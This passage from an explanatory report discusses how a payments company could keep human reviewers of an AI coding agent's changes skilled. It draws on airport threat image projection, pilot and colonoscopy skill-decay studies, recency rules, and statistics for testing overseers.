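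The day would take less than 0.5% of the reviewers' working time in a year. Building the cases would take more work. Because the five groups practise different kinds, the company needs two faulty changes of every kind for training and at least one more for the test, or 60 in all, as well as the 24 sound ones. Engineers would have to check every case, and replace some whenever a new version of the agent starts to make different mistakes.

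## Planting known failures in live work

After a day of practice on 24 faulty changes, the payments reviewer returns to a job in which she can expect 0.88 serious failures a year. The readiness she gained in training may fade as she reviews mostly correct changes. The company could try to prevent this with planted failures, which are known failures that an organisation inserts into live work to give its overseers practice or to test them. The reviewer does not know when one is coming. After she makes her decision, she learns that the company planted the fault and whether she caught it.

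### Fictional threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports have used this method for at least two decades. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags, hardly any of which contain a weapon. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* (2025) lists the library of fictional threats approved for the country's screening equipment.

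*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, sets out how a TIP system has to work. Nothing may show the screener that a fictional threat is coming or is already on the screen. Threats have to appear all over the image instead of in one fixed place. A message must then appear in any of four situations:

- The screener flagged a fictional threat.
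- The screener missed a fictional threat.
- The screener flagged a bag when the software had inserted nothing.
- The software tried to insert a threat and visibly failed.

When a screener flags a bag and learns that the software inserted nothing, she knows her suspicion is about the bag itself and has to follow it up.

Each screener logs in with a personal identifier, and the system can store individual results for at least 12 months. Only authorised people can change the settings. The share of images with planted threats must be adjustable, but the regulation does not specify a value.

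Some systems show a complete stored image of a different bag with a threat inside. Staff can check these images for mistakes beforehand, but the method works only where the screener can't see the bags going into the machine. The regulation also requires a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same complete image twice within 12 months.

At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

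There is little public evidence on how much threat image projection (TIP) improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said TIP made the job more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and TIP performance data are secret, so outsiders have to rely mostly on experiments.

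### Bursts of frequent failures

In experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. During a long search for rare guns and knives, people saw a short run of images, half of which contained a target, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) studied this question with new screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked at five sets of bags, with threats common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain some of this, since the fifth set came last. The result also covers only the next set of bags, so it doesn't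 show whether the improvement would last a month.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, attributes the carry-over to people's expectations. They got feedback only during the burst, so they judged how common targets were from the burst and kept flagging more readily afterwards. If so, the effect should wear off once people realise that targets have become rare again. In the coding experiment described earlier, alertness after a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task, though the experiment had very few participants.

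Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets would work as well if they were spread out. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays. Only 10% of the displays had a T, and the students got no feedback. They then added 50 displays with feedback to a second search of the same kind. Some students got the added displays in a burst, with a T in half of them, while others got them scattered through the search, with a T in every one. Both methods helped students find the ordinary Ts, with no detectable difference between the methods, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

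In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted displays improved detection even without feedback. The researchers conclude that planting works mainly by making a target seem more common. Feedback still helped overall, and people got better at detecting the rarely planted target only if they received feedback.

These results may not apply to false alarms at the payments company. Becker and colleagues think that planting drew people's eyes towards things that looked like the target, which would raise sensitivity, but they could not calculate d′, the measure of sensitivity, because false alarms were so rare. Someone looking for a T can rule out an L as soon as they examine it, whereas many odd-looking software changes turn out to be sound. The company should therefore expect extra false alarms, as in the 2007 experiments.

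In the scattered version of the experiment, one in six displays was planted. At that rate, the payments reviewer would get about 33 planted failures a day, which no company would accept. So the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of planting two a month.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which images are read twice. Planting targets could still be worthwhile where an organization can't afford to have everything read twice, as at the payments company.

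*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a similar method for organisations that use AI in work such as software maintenance. They would plant known errors in cases that someone has otherwise verified, mainly to measure whether people can still detect errors without their usual automated checker. The mammography study by Evans and colleagues, who slipped 100 cases into a hospital's normal workload, at least shows that planting is practical in skilled work.

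Some researchers have changed people's expectations without planting anything. They falsely told participants that they had missed a target, and the participants then flagged more readily. This would be a bad idea at the payments company. A reviewer who was told that a sound change was faulty would learn the wrong warning signs, and would stop believing the feedback if she found out it was false.

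### How many to plant

Suppose the payments company plants one failure in every 2,000 changes, or 22 a year for each reviewer. Together with the real failures, the share of changes with a fault is

1/2,000 + 1/50,000 = 0.00052, or about 1 in 1,923

An ideal reviewer in her position would now flag a change once the evidence is about 1.9 times as likely to come from a faulty change as from a sound one, down from 50 times. If she follows this rule and her d′ is 2.5, her criterion falls from 1.56 to 0.26. She catches 84% of failures instead of 38%, but raises about 13 false alarms a day instead of 0.5.

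This calculation assumes that planted failures look like real ones, and that the reviewer minds missing a planted failure as much as missing a real one. About 25 of every 26 failures she sees are now planted, and if she didn't mind missing those, she would have no reason to change her criterion. The calculation also assumes that d′ stays at 2.5. Practice might raise it, but many extra flags might tire her and lower it.

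The table applies the same assumptions to other rates. Its last column compares each rate with planting nothing.

| Planted failures | Per reviewer per year | Real failures caught | False alarms a day | Extra false alarms for each extra real failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38% | 0.5 | – |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.2 | 57% | 2.1 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8.8 | 74% | 6.4 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22 | 84% | 13 | 6,800 |
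| 1 in 500 | 88 | 94% | 33 | 14,600 |

At one in 2,000, fifty reviewers would catch about 20 more real failures a year and hold up about 138,000 more sound changes. If a miss does only 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the extra false alarms do more harm than the extra catches prevent. The ideal reviewer was already balancing the two kinds of mistake correctly, and planting affects her decisions as much as exaggerating the harm of a miss by a factor of 26.

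Planting makes more sense for real reviewers, who may fall short of the ideal. The reviewer whose quiet years had persuaded her that failures occur once in 500,000 changes caught only 11% of them. If she took full account of one planted failure per 50,000 changes, which is less than one a year, she would catch about 39%. In theory, then, a company needs very few planted failures to correct an underestimate, but one a year probably wouldn't change anybody's habits in practice.

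The company could start by planting failures at a rate of about one in 20,000 and count false alarms for several months before deciding whether to raise the rate. Each increase adds more false alarms per additional real failure caught than the last. Going from one in 5,000 to one in 2,000 adds about 17,000 false alarms for each additional real failure caught, and a company should accept that only if it greatly fears missing one.

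### Losing trust in the agent

Bainbridge noted that people often suggest raising the rate of signals artificially to keep operators attentive. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting the system.

TIP mostly avoids this problem. The fictional threat appears to be in a passenger's bag, so the screener has no reason to think the X-ray machine is broken. But a planted fault in a software change looks like the agent's own work, so Bainbridge's warning applies to the payments company. With 22 planted failures and 0.88 real ones a year, a reviewer could easily conclude that the agent is far worse than it is.

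Immediate feedback should help, because the reviewer learns each time that the company, not the agent, made the mistake. The company can also publish the agent's real record. The agent gets one change in 50,000 seriously wrong, but about one in 1,923 of the changes on the reviewer's screen has a serious fault, including planted faults. She needs the first figure to judge the agent and the second to decide how carefully to read. If the company occasionally asks reviewers how often the agent really fails and they answer "once in 2,000", the feedback isn't working.

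Some loss of trust would be useful anyway, since the students in the spacecraft simulation became more watchful after they experienced missed alarms. Distrust is harmful when reviewers reject sound work or redo the agent's work themselves.

Reviewers might also stop taking real failures seriously. Someone who has caught 20 planted double payments may assume that the next one is an exercise and not warn anyone. The company can do what airports do and have reviewers treat every fault as real until they get a message saying it was planted. When reviewers flag a change that nobody tampered with, the message tells them that nobody did.

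### Fakes that reviewers recognise

Planted failures teach the wrong lesson if people learn to recognize them as planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some images, the software had put the threat in an impossible position, such as halfway through the heel of a shoe. Others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it.

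The problem depended heavily on where the software put the threat. Screeners found fault with 8% of the images in which the threat appeared in a bag and 65% of those in which it appeared among loose items in a tray. The researchers recommend putting threats in bags more often, but not always, because screeners might pay less attention to trays if the software never put threats there.

The researchers argue that TIP is still useful because most images looked realistic and screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a separate test of threat detection. But the airport's average TIP hit rate of 88% probably overstates the share of real threats its screeners would catch. The ratings may also understate the problem, because screeners rarely see real bombs and might not notice that a fake one has the wrong colour.

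For the payments company, the equivalent of a gun on a purse is a fault that the agent would never produce, or one with an unusually clumsy description. The company should mainly plant faulty changes that the agent wrote, taken from the incident records or the adversarial searches. A few reviewers could rate each new batch before the company plants it, as the screeners did, and then skip that batch in their own work. The company should also remove clues outside the code, such as an odd time stamp or a missing link to the original request.

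### Practice limited to known kinds

The company can plant only failures that somebody has thought of. Becker and colleagues found that this limits the benefit. When people searched for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. When a fifth of the planted targets were Os, they also got a little better at finding Os.

Eye tracking suggests why. In displays without a target, people's first dozen glances went more often to shapes that resembled the target researchers had planted most. A reviewer who keeps meeting planted refund faults might similarly open the refund code first and reach the code that stores bank details late or never. The experiment found no significant decline for the target never planted, but the students in it had no deadline, while a reviewer has 2.4 minutes for each change.

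The company should therefore spread planted failures across its whole list instead of repeating a few. At a rate of one in 2,000, each reviewer could see each of the 20 kinds about once a year. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might also help people find other weapons, but they say this needs testing. If they are right, planting failures from all five families in the training programme might help reviewers catch new failures from those families, but it wouldn't help much with failures outside them.

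### Added workload

Reading 22 planted changes takes a reviewer less than an hour a year. Most of the extra work from planting comes from false alarms. Without planting, fifty ideal reviewers flag about 24 changes a day, which one specialist can handle at 20 minutes each. With one planted failure in every 2,000 changes, they flag about 650 a day, and the company needs 27 specialists. With one in every 20,000, it needs four or five.

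The company could reduce this burden by having reviewers do a quick check before they pass a flag on. Following £100 through the new code might settle most doubts in a few minutes. But 13 such checks a day, at five minutes each, would take a reviewer more than an hour, so she would need fewer changes to review. If the company adds planted failures without reducing the daily 200 changes, reviewers will probably rush, and the company might not get the benefit it wanted from planting them.

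Engineers also have to build the planted changes. Different reviewers can get the same one if they don't warn each other, but no reviewer should get it twice within a year.

### Keeping planted failures out of live payments

When a screener misses a fictional bomb, nothing dangerous gets on the aircraft, but a payments reviewer who misses a planted double-payment bug has approved working code that would pay merchants twice. The company has to make sure that this code never runs.

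The best protection is to show the faulty change on the review screen without ever putting it in the system that releases software, so that approving it releases nothing. The company needs other safeguards in case that separation fails.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Faulty code reaches the release system by mistake | The release system checks every change against a list of planted ones, and releases nothing if it can't read the list |
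| The agent or another engineer copies the faulty code | Planted changes sit in separate storage that neither can read |
| Nobody reviews the sound change that the planted one replaced | The original goes to a different reviewer |
| A planted failure distracts people during a real emergency | A named administrator can stop all planting at once |
| A planted change goes missing | The administrator compares the number planted with the number removed every day, and stops releases if they differ |

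Planted changes that reviewers approve have to be removed very reliably before they go live. At a planting rate of one in 2,000, fifty reviewers would get 1,100 planted changes a year and approve about 180 of them. If removal failed once in 1,000 approvals, a planted failure would go live every five or six years. If it failed once in ten, about 18 would go live each year, almost as many as the 20 extra real failures that planting would help reviewers catch.

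The company should test that it can remove planted changes, using harmless ones such as a reworded comment, before it plants anything dangerous. Some failures, such as leaked bank details, are too harmful to plant in live work. Reviewers should practise on those in short sessions on a test system with no access to real data.

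## Keeping skill alive between failures

At the cautious planting rate of one in 20,000, a payments reviewer sees about two planted failures a year, and each of the 20 kinds about once every nine years. Her ability to handle a kind after such a gap depends partly on which skills it requires, because people lose some skills much faster than others.

### Which skills fade first

Manual control, such as keeping an aircraft level by hand, seems to last well without practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and work the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and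 recognising abnormal situations.

Today's airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different automatic systems in turn. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and all had once trained thoroughly in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacon. Only two still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating by beacon alone.

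The pilots' manual control was mostly intact. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand without a flight director missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not significant. They had more trouble controlling speed in a missed approach, the busy climb away from a runway after a pilot abandons a landing.

Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum height. The pilots failed to keep checking where they were and what came next, although nearly all of them could still tune and follow a beacon.

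The researchers also created three instrument faults after secretly switching off the system that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind the true height | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
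| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost everyone noticed the faults, but many struggled to work out what was wrong or to decide what to trust and do. Most pilots followed the lagging altimeter even though it conflicted with the flight director. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. A payments reviewer who had lost the same skills might still sense that a change was odd, but approve it because she could not trace the payment through the code.

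Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the pilots who daydreamed may have been less attentive that day. The experiment had only 16 participants, too few to separate the two explanations.

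The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone had forgotten. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, which should worry anyone who relies on refresher courses. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar faults.

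None of this gives a rate of forgetting that the payments company could use. Gan and Gan cite reviews which found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and that how well they retain a skill depends on how well they first learned it, how often they refresh it and how complex the task is. The four-month result suggests that an annual course would leave reviewers with poor diagnostic skills for much of the year.

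### Recent practice and long experience

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that the most experienced overseers need the least practice. In the study, 126 airline pilots, selected at random by their airline, flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the autopilot or flight director. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the four groups of pilots.

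| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, with a typical sideways error about twice as large between 1,000 and 270 feet. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or the time since flight school.

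The errors were mostly small. Typical sideways errors, measured in dots on the cockpit display, were below 0.15 for short-haul pilots and below 0.3 for long-haul pilots. Licensing standards allow one dot. But a few pilots can fall well short even when the average is good. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report results for 57 pilots, apparently including many of the same people. Seven of 27 long-haul captains made errors large enough that they would have failed a licensing test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers.

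The main weakness is that every short-haul pilot flew an Airbus A320 and every long-haul pilot flew the much heavier A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but some of the gap between the groups could still come from the aircraft. Each fleet included both captains and first officers, which helps to separate the effect of practice from those of age and experience, but not from that of the aircraft type. Researchers could separate practice from aircraft type by giving some long-haul pilots, chosen at random, extra practice and seeing whether they improved.

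All 57 pilots had four simulator sessions a year, so those sessions apparently did not make up for a lack of daily practice. However, the captains' two latest sessions had focused more on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying. A company can't assume that simulator time maintains a skill unless people use that skill there.

People do not always know when they have become rusty. Gillen (2010) reports in *Diminishing Skills?* that 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots in Gillen's research had overrated their own skills.

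### Colonoscopies without AI

Evidence from medicine is closer to the payments reviewer's job, since doctors also inspect things with a machine's help. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas. Gan and Gan report that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

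One explanation is that doctors came to rely on the AI and lost some skill. But this was an observational study, so the researchers did not randomly assign exposure to AI. Gan and Gan note that the mix of patients and the effort doctors made may also have changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 35% of high-risk patients and 15% of low-risk patients. If 67% of patients are high-risk, the overall rate is 28.4%. If only 37% are, the rate is 22.4%, even though the doctors are as skilled as before. This could happen if clinics started using AI mainly for high-risk patients, so that those examined without it were mostly low-risk. The shift would have to be large to explain the whole fall, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

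Doctors might also keep their skill but search less carefully when the AI is off, because they are used to its help. The patient would be no better off, but a reminder or a slower examination might get doctors to search carefully again, whereas regaining lost skill would take practice.

Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, because it comes from one before-and-after comparison. A stronger study would introduce AI at different clinics in random order and regularly test doctors without it. If detection fell at each clinic only after that clinic began using AI, a general change over time would be a much less likely explanation. Testing doctors on the same recorded cases each time would rule out a change in the mix of patients as the cause.

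Even if AI caused the entire fall, clinics might still do better with it. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate while doctors were using it, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. The gains were about 14 and 9 percentage points, compared with a possible loss of 6 points when doctors work without AI. On that rough comparison, a clinic would find more adenomas overall if doctors used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. It would still need a plan for days when the AI was unavailable.

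### Rules that require recent practice

Some regulators don't leave practice to employers. Gan and Gan summarise the US rules in force in September 2026:

| Overseer | Minimum practice | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter | Annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary, and an annual operating test |
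| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days | Separate training and testing rules also apply |

A reactor operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to full duty. The requirement is useful because an overseer who has been away may have forgotten things and will not know what has changed.

Counting shifts or landings shows that someone has done the job recently, but not that they can handle a failure. A reactor operator could complete every required shift while the plant runs normally. If the payments company copied the rule of seven shifts a quarter, any full-time reviewer would meet it within two weeks, but would encounter an average of only 0.22 serious failures in the whole quarter.

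A minimum practice requirement can be too low even for the skill it covers. The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles*, who worked for a European airline, had made the equivalent of about 7 to 10 landings in 90 days, well above the US minimum of three. They still flew less accurately than pilots who landed more often. The 747 pilots in Casner's experiment had not practised navigation by beacon at all in the past year, despite flying an average of 623 hours.

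Practicing abnormal events every year comes closer to what overseers must do in a rare failure. Its value depends on which events trainers choose and how much they vary them, because people can learn to pass a familiar exercise without being ready for an event they haven't practiced.

Regulators may not know how much practice people get. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. The payments company could avoid this problem by recording which kinds of failure each reviewer has practised and when, not only their attendance.

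### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Practice costs money, and better automation can make it seem less worthwhile. In Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation could sensibly let its people's skills decline even if it accounts for all the harm from missed errors.

In their model, people look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes out of action. At the payments company, the checker might be software that rates how suspicious each change looks. Detection depends on d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier. Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared:

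d′² = evidence available without specialist skill + human skill + evidence from the checker

The organisation loses 15% of its skill each period and can replace it through practice, which takes people away from other work, or through training. The checker is unavailable in 20% of periods in the long run, often for several in a row. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors.

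Gan and Gan compare three checkers, assuming that people wrongly flag 5% of sound cases. Each outage begins after the checker has worked for a long time.

| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors detected, checker working | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
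| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented settings, not from measurements of any organisation. They show that the fall in detection from 75.0% to 21.5% is possible, but not how likely or how large a similar fall would be at a real company. In the model, detection recovers because the organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails.

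The result depends mainly on the assumption that people and the checker can substitute for each other. For an organisation with a skill level of 0.48, adding one unit of skill would raise detection from about 53% to 64% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strongest, which leaves few errors for people to catch. During an outage, the same unit would raise detection from 21.5% to 37%, but outages are the exception. Most of the time, therefore, the organisation gains less from spending on skill as the checker improves.

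The opposite could happen if a better tool made expertise more useful. For example, a checker might produce detailed payment traces that only a skilled reviewer could interpret. People and the checker might also make the same mistakes, and then adding their evidence together would be wrong. The payments company would need to find out how its reviewers and checker work together before relying on these results.

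The strongest checker is still the best choice overall in the model. Averaged over a long period that includes outages, an organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest. During outages alone, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% with the weakest. Low skill may do little harm if the payments company can stop releasing changes during an outage. If it has to keep releasing urgent changes, it may need a minimum standard for catching errors during outages as well as a good average.

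Such a standard need not be expensive. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always keeping enough skill to detect at least half of errors without the checker. With the strongest checker, the standard raises the organisation's total cost by about 15%, but the total is still lower than with either of the other two checkers. The standard adds no cost with those two, because the organisation already keeps enough skill to meet it.

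An organisation that bears only part of the harm from a failure has less reason to keep people skilled. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 and detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 2.46 and 50% for one that bears all of it. If merchants would bear most of the loss from a faulty payout, the payments company might give its staff too little practice even if it made no miscalculation.

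The model covers only outages that people notice. If the checker fails without anyone noticing, the company won't start rebuilding skill, and reviewers may take the lack of warnings as evidence that a change is safe. The model also leaves out automation bias, so while the checker is working, reviewers who defer to it would do worse than the table shows.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

A company may plan to retrain people when an outage begins, but skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work through a separate example in which an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls like this:

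| Periods since the outage began | Skill, starting at 1 | Skill, starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

It falls below the requirement after one period. To have 1 left after three rounds of loss, it has to start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

or about 37% more than it needs on the first day. There are three rounds of loss instead of four because the new training arrives in time for the fourth period. If training took eight periods to count, the organisation would need 1 ÷ 0.9⁷ = 2.09, more than double the requirement.

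Suppose the organisation wants its reviewers to catch at least half of errors throughout those four periods, with the same 5% false-alarm rate as before. They need a skill level of about 2.46 at the end, so they must start at 2.46 × 1.372 = 3.37. At that level, they would detect about 60% of errors on the first day. A company that tested its reviewers just before an outage and found that they caught exactly half would therefore be too late to meet this target.

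Regular training can replace the reserve. If training the organisation has already scheduled adds 0.1 each period, it exactly offsets the loss (1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 1), so the organisation needs to start with only 1. It may also need less if people regain skill by working without the checker, or if the outage ends sooner.

Staff turnover increases the need for training. If five of the payments company's 50 reviewers leave every year and untrained people replace them, the company loses about 10% of its reviewing skill each year, even if nobody forgets anything. Hiring experienced people would help, but they would still have to learn how this agent tends to fail.

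### Accepting more false alarms during an outage

An organisation can also detect more errors without extra skill if people flag cases more readily. By the formula for d′ given earlier, detecting 90% of errors with 5% false alarms takes a d′ of 2.93 (1.282 + 1.645). The square of this is 8.56. Evidence available without specialist skill supplies 0.25 of that, so human skill must supply the other 8.31. If the organisation accepts 20% false alarms, the required d′ falls to 2.12 (1.282 + 0.842), and human skill must supply 4.26, about half as much.

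The effect is also large at the start of an outage. In Gan and Gan's illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 50.0% to 78.9% for the organisation with the middle checker, and from 21.5% to 50.6% for the one with the strongest checker.

That would delay many sound changes at the payments company. If each reviewer still saw 200 changes a day, a 20% false-alarm rate would hold up about 40 sound ones per reviewer, or 2,000 across the company. A specialist can check only 24 a day, so the company would also have to reduce the number of changes, perhaps by releasing only the most urgent tenth until the checker came back. Each reviewer would then have 20 changes a day, with 24 minutes for each, and could investigate most of her own doubts.

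Managers should agree on this plan in advance, tell reviewers when it starts, and assure them that nobody will blame them for the extra delays. The ideal reviewer described earlier flags 0.24% of sound changes. If people with the middle organisation's unaided d′ of 1.645 kept to that rate during an outage, they would catch only about 12% of errors.

### A practice schedule for payments reviewers

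The payments company could give each reviewer an hour of practice a month on eight changes, four faulty and four sound. Reviewing them at 4 minutes each, plus the same feedback as on the training day, would take 52 minutes. Over a year, the practice would take about 0.7% of her working time and show her 48 faulty changes, so she would see each of the 20 kinds two or three times a year instead of about once in 23 years.

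The practice cases should change every month and require the overseer to diagnose the fault and choose a response, because these skills seem to fade faster than the ability to notice that something is odd. If a case involves a leaked bank detail, for example, she should have to find out who could read it, decide whether to stop the release, and say whom to tell. A quiz on the list of failures would be easier to run, but it would mainly exercise her memory.

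Reviewers also need to practise without the checker. For one morning each quarter, the company could hide the checker's rating of each real change until the reviewer has made her decision. She would then see the rating and re-examine any change where it differed from her decision before the change went live, so the checker's protection would remain in place. The company would need to assign her fewer changes that morning, since working without help takes longer.

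Reviewers could also write some software. Half a day every two weeks would take 5% of their time, far more than the monthly practice, but it would keep them familiar with how the payment system works. This might be more suitable for the specialists who handle flagged changes than for all 50 reviewers.

The monthly interval is only a guess. The company could randomly assign half of the reviewers to an hour of practice every month and the other half to an hour every four months, then compare how well they handle new faulty changes after a year. If the two groups did equally well, the company could choose the longer interval and save each reviewer nine hours of practice a year. If the second group did worse, the company would know that four months was too long for at least some of the skills.

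## Testing whether an overseer would catch the failure

To compare two practice schedules, the payments company has to measure how well its reviewers catch failures they have never encountered. A customer or regulator who is told that "a person checks every change" needs the same measurement. Too few failures occur in ordinary work to measure this, so someone has to run a test.

### Running the test

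The test needs a claim precise enough to be wrong. "Reviewers check the agent's code" is too vague. A better claim would be that a reviewer catches at least 80% of the changes that would pay a merchant twice, before release, while holding up no more than 2% of sound changes. The company can then take these steps in order:

1. Name the failure and the time limit. A reviewer who finds a double payment after ten minutes has failed if the payouts leave after five.
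2. Fix what information the reviewer will have. She should see the same screen, descriptions and logs as in her normal work, or whatever would remain if a tool broke down.
3. Use cases she has not seen, with answers that other people have established. Engineers who did not build a case should run it and confirm what it does.
4. Include sound cases, some of them suspicious-looking. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
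5. Test her both with her usual aids and without them, on different cases. Half of the reviewers should start with the aids and half without, so that practice during the test doesn't favour either condition.
6. Include kinds of failure that the company held back from training, and report the results for those separately.

Gan and Gan add a caution about the second step. An automated checker may stop working because the code has changed into something it was never validated on. Reviewers would then have to review unfamiliar code without the checker, so a test on familiar code would be too easy. Switching off the checker also leaves other sources of error in place. If a reviewer and a second AI model both rely on the same outdated guide to a partner bank's settlements, they may make the same mistake.

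A reviewer should explain each rejection in a sentence, and the company should not count a correct rejection she made for the wrong reason. The test should also record what she did next, because a reviewer who spots a live double payment but doesn't pause the payouts has not prevented the harm.

### Why test scores overstate performance at work

A test can overestimate how often reviewers would catch a failure in real work, because half of its cases may be faulty and reviewers know they are being tested. The radiologists described earlier missed more than twice as many of the same cancers in the clinic as in a test like this. The most direct remedy is to plant the test cases in live work, but collecting enough results that way could take years.

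A quicker method is to take the reviewer's sensitivity from the test and her readiness to flag from her normal work. Suppose she catches 80% of faulty changes in the test and flags 10% of sound ones, which gives the d′ of 2.12 calculated earlier. At work, she flags only one sound change a day out of 200, or 0.5%. Her expected hit rate H at work is then

z(H) = d′ + z(0.005) = 2.12 − 2.58 = −0.46, so H = 0.32

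A reviewer who scores 80% in the test may therefore catch only about 32% of the same failures at work. This estimate assumes that her d′ is the same in both settings and that the evidence is normally distributed. If her mind wanders more during ordinary reviews than during a test, she will catch even fewer. The company could check the estimate with a small number of planted failures.

### How many cases are enough

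A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. If an overseer's true detection rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is pⁿ. The lowest rate that a perfect score supports with 95% confidence is the one at which such a score would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

An overseer who catches only 86% of failures would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 20 failures does not support a claim that the overseer catches 95%. Supporting that claim would take 59 out of 59.

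| Test result | Detection rate it supports with 95% confidence | Chance that someone who really catches 98% does at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 90% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 67% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 30% |
| 92 of 93 | 95% | 44% |
| 122 of 124 | 95% | 55% |

Because the 59-case test allows no misses, a very good reviewer who catches 98% of failures would still fail it 70% of the time, as the last column shows. A longer test that allows one or two misses is fairer and supports the same claim.

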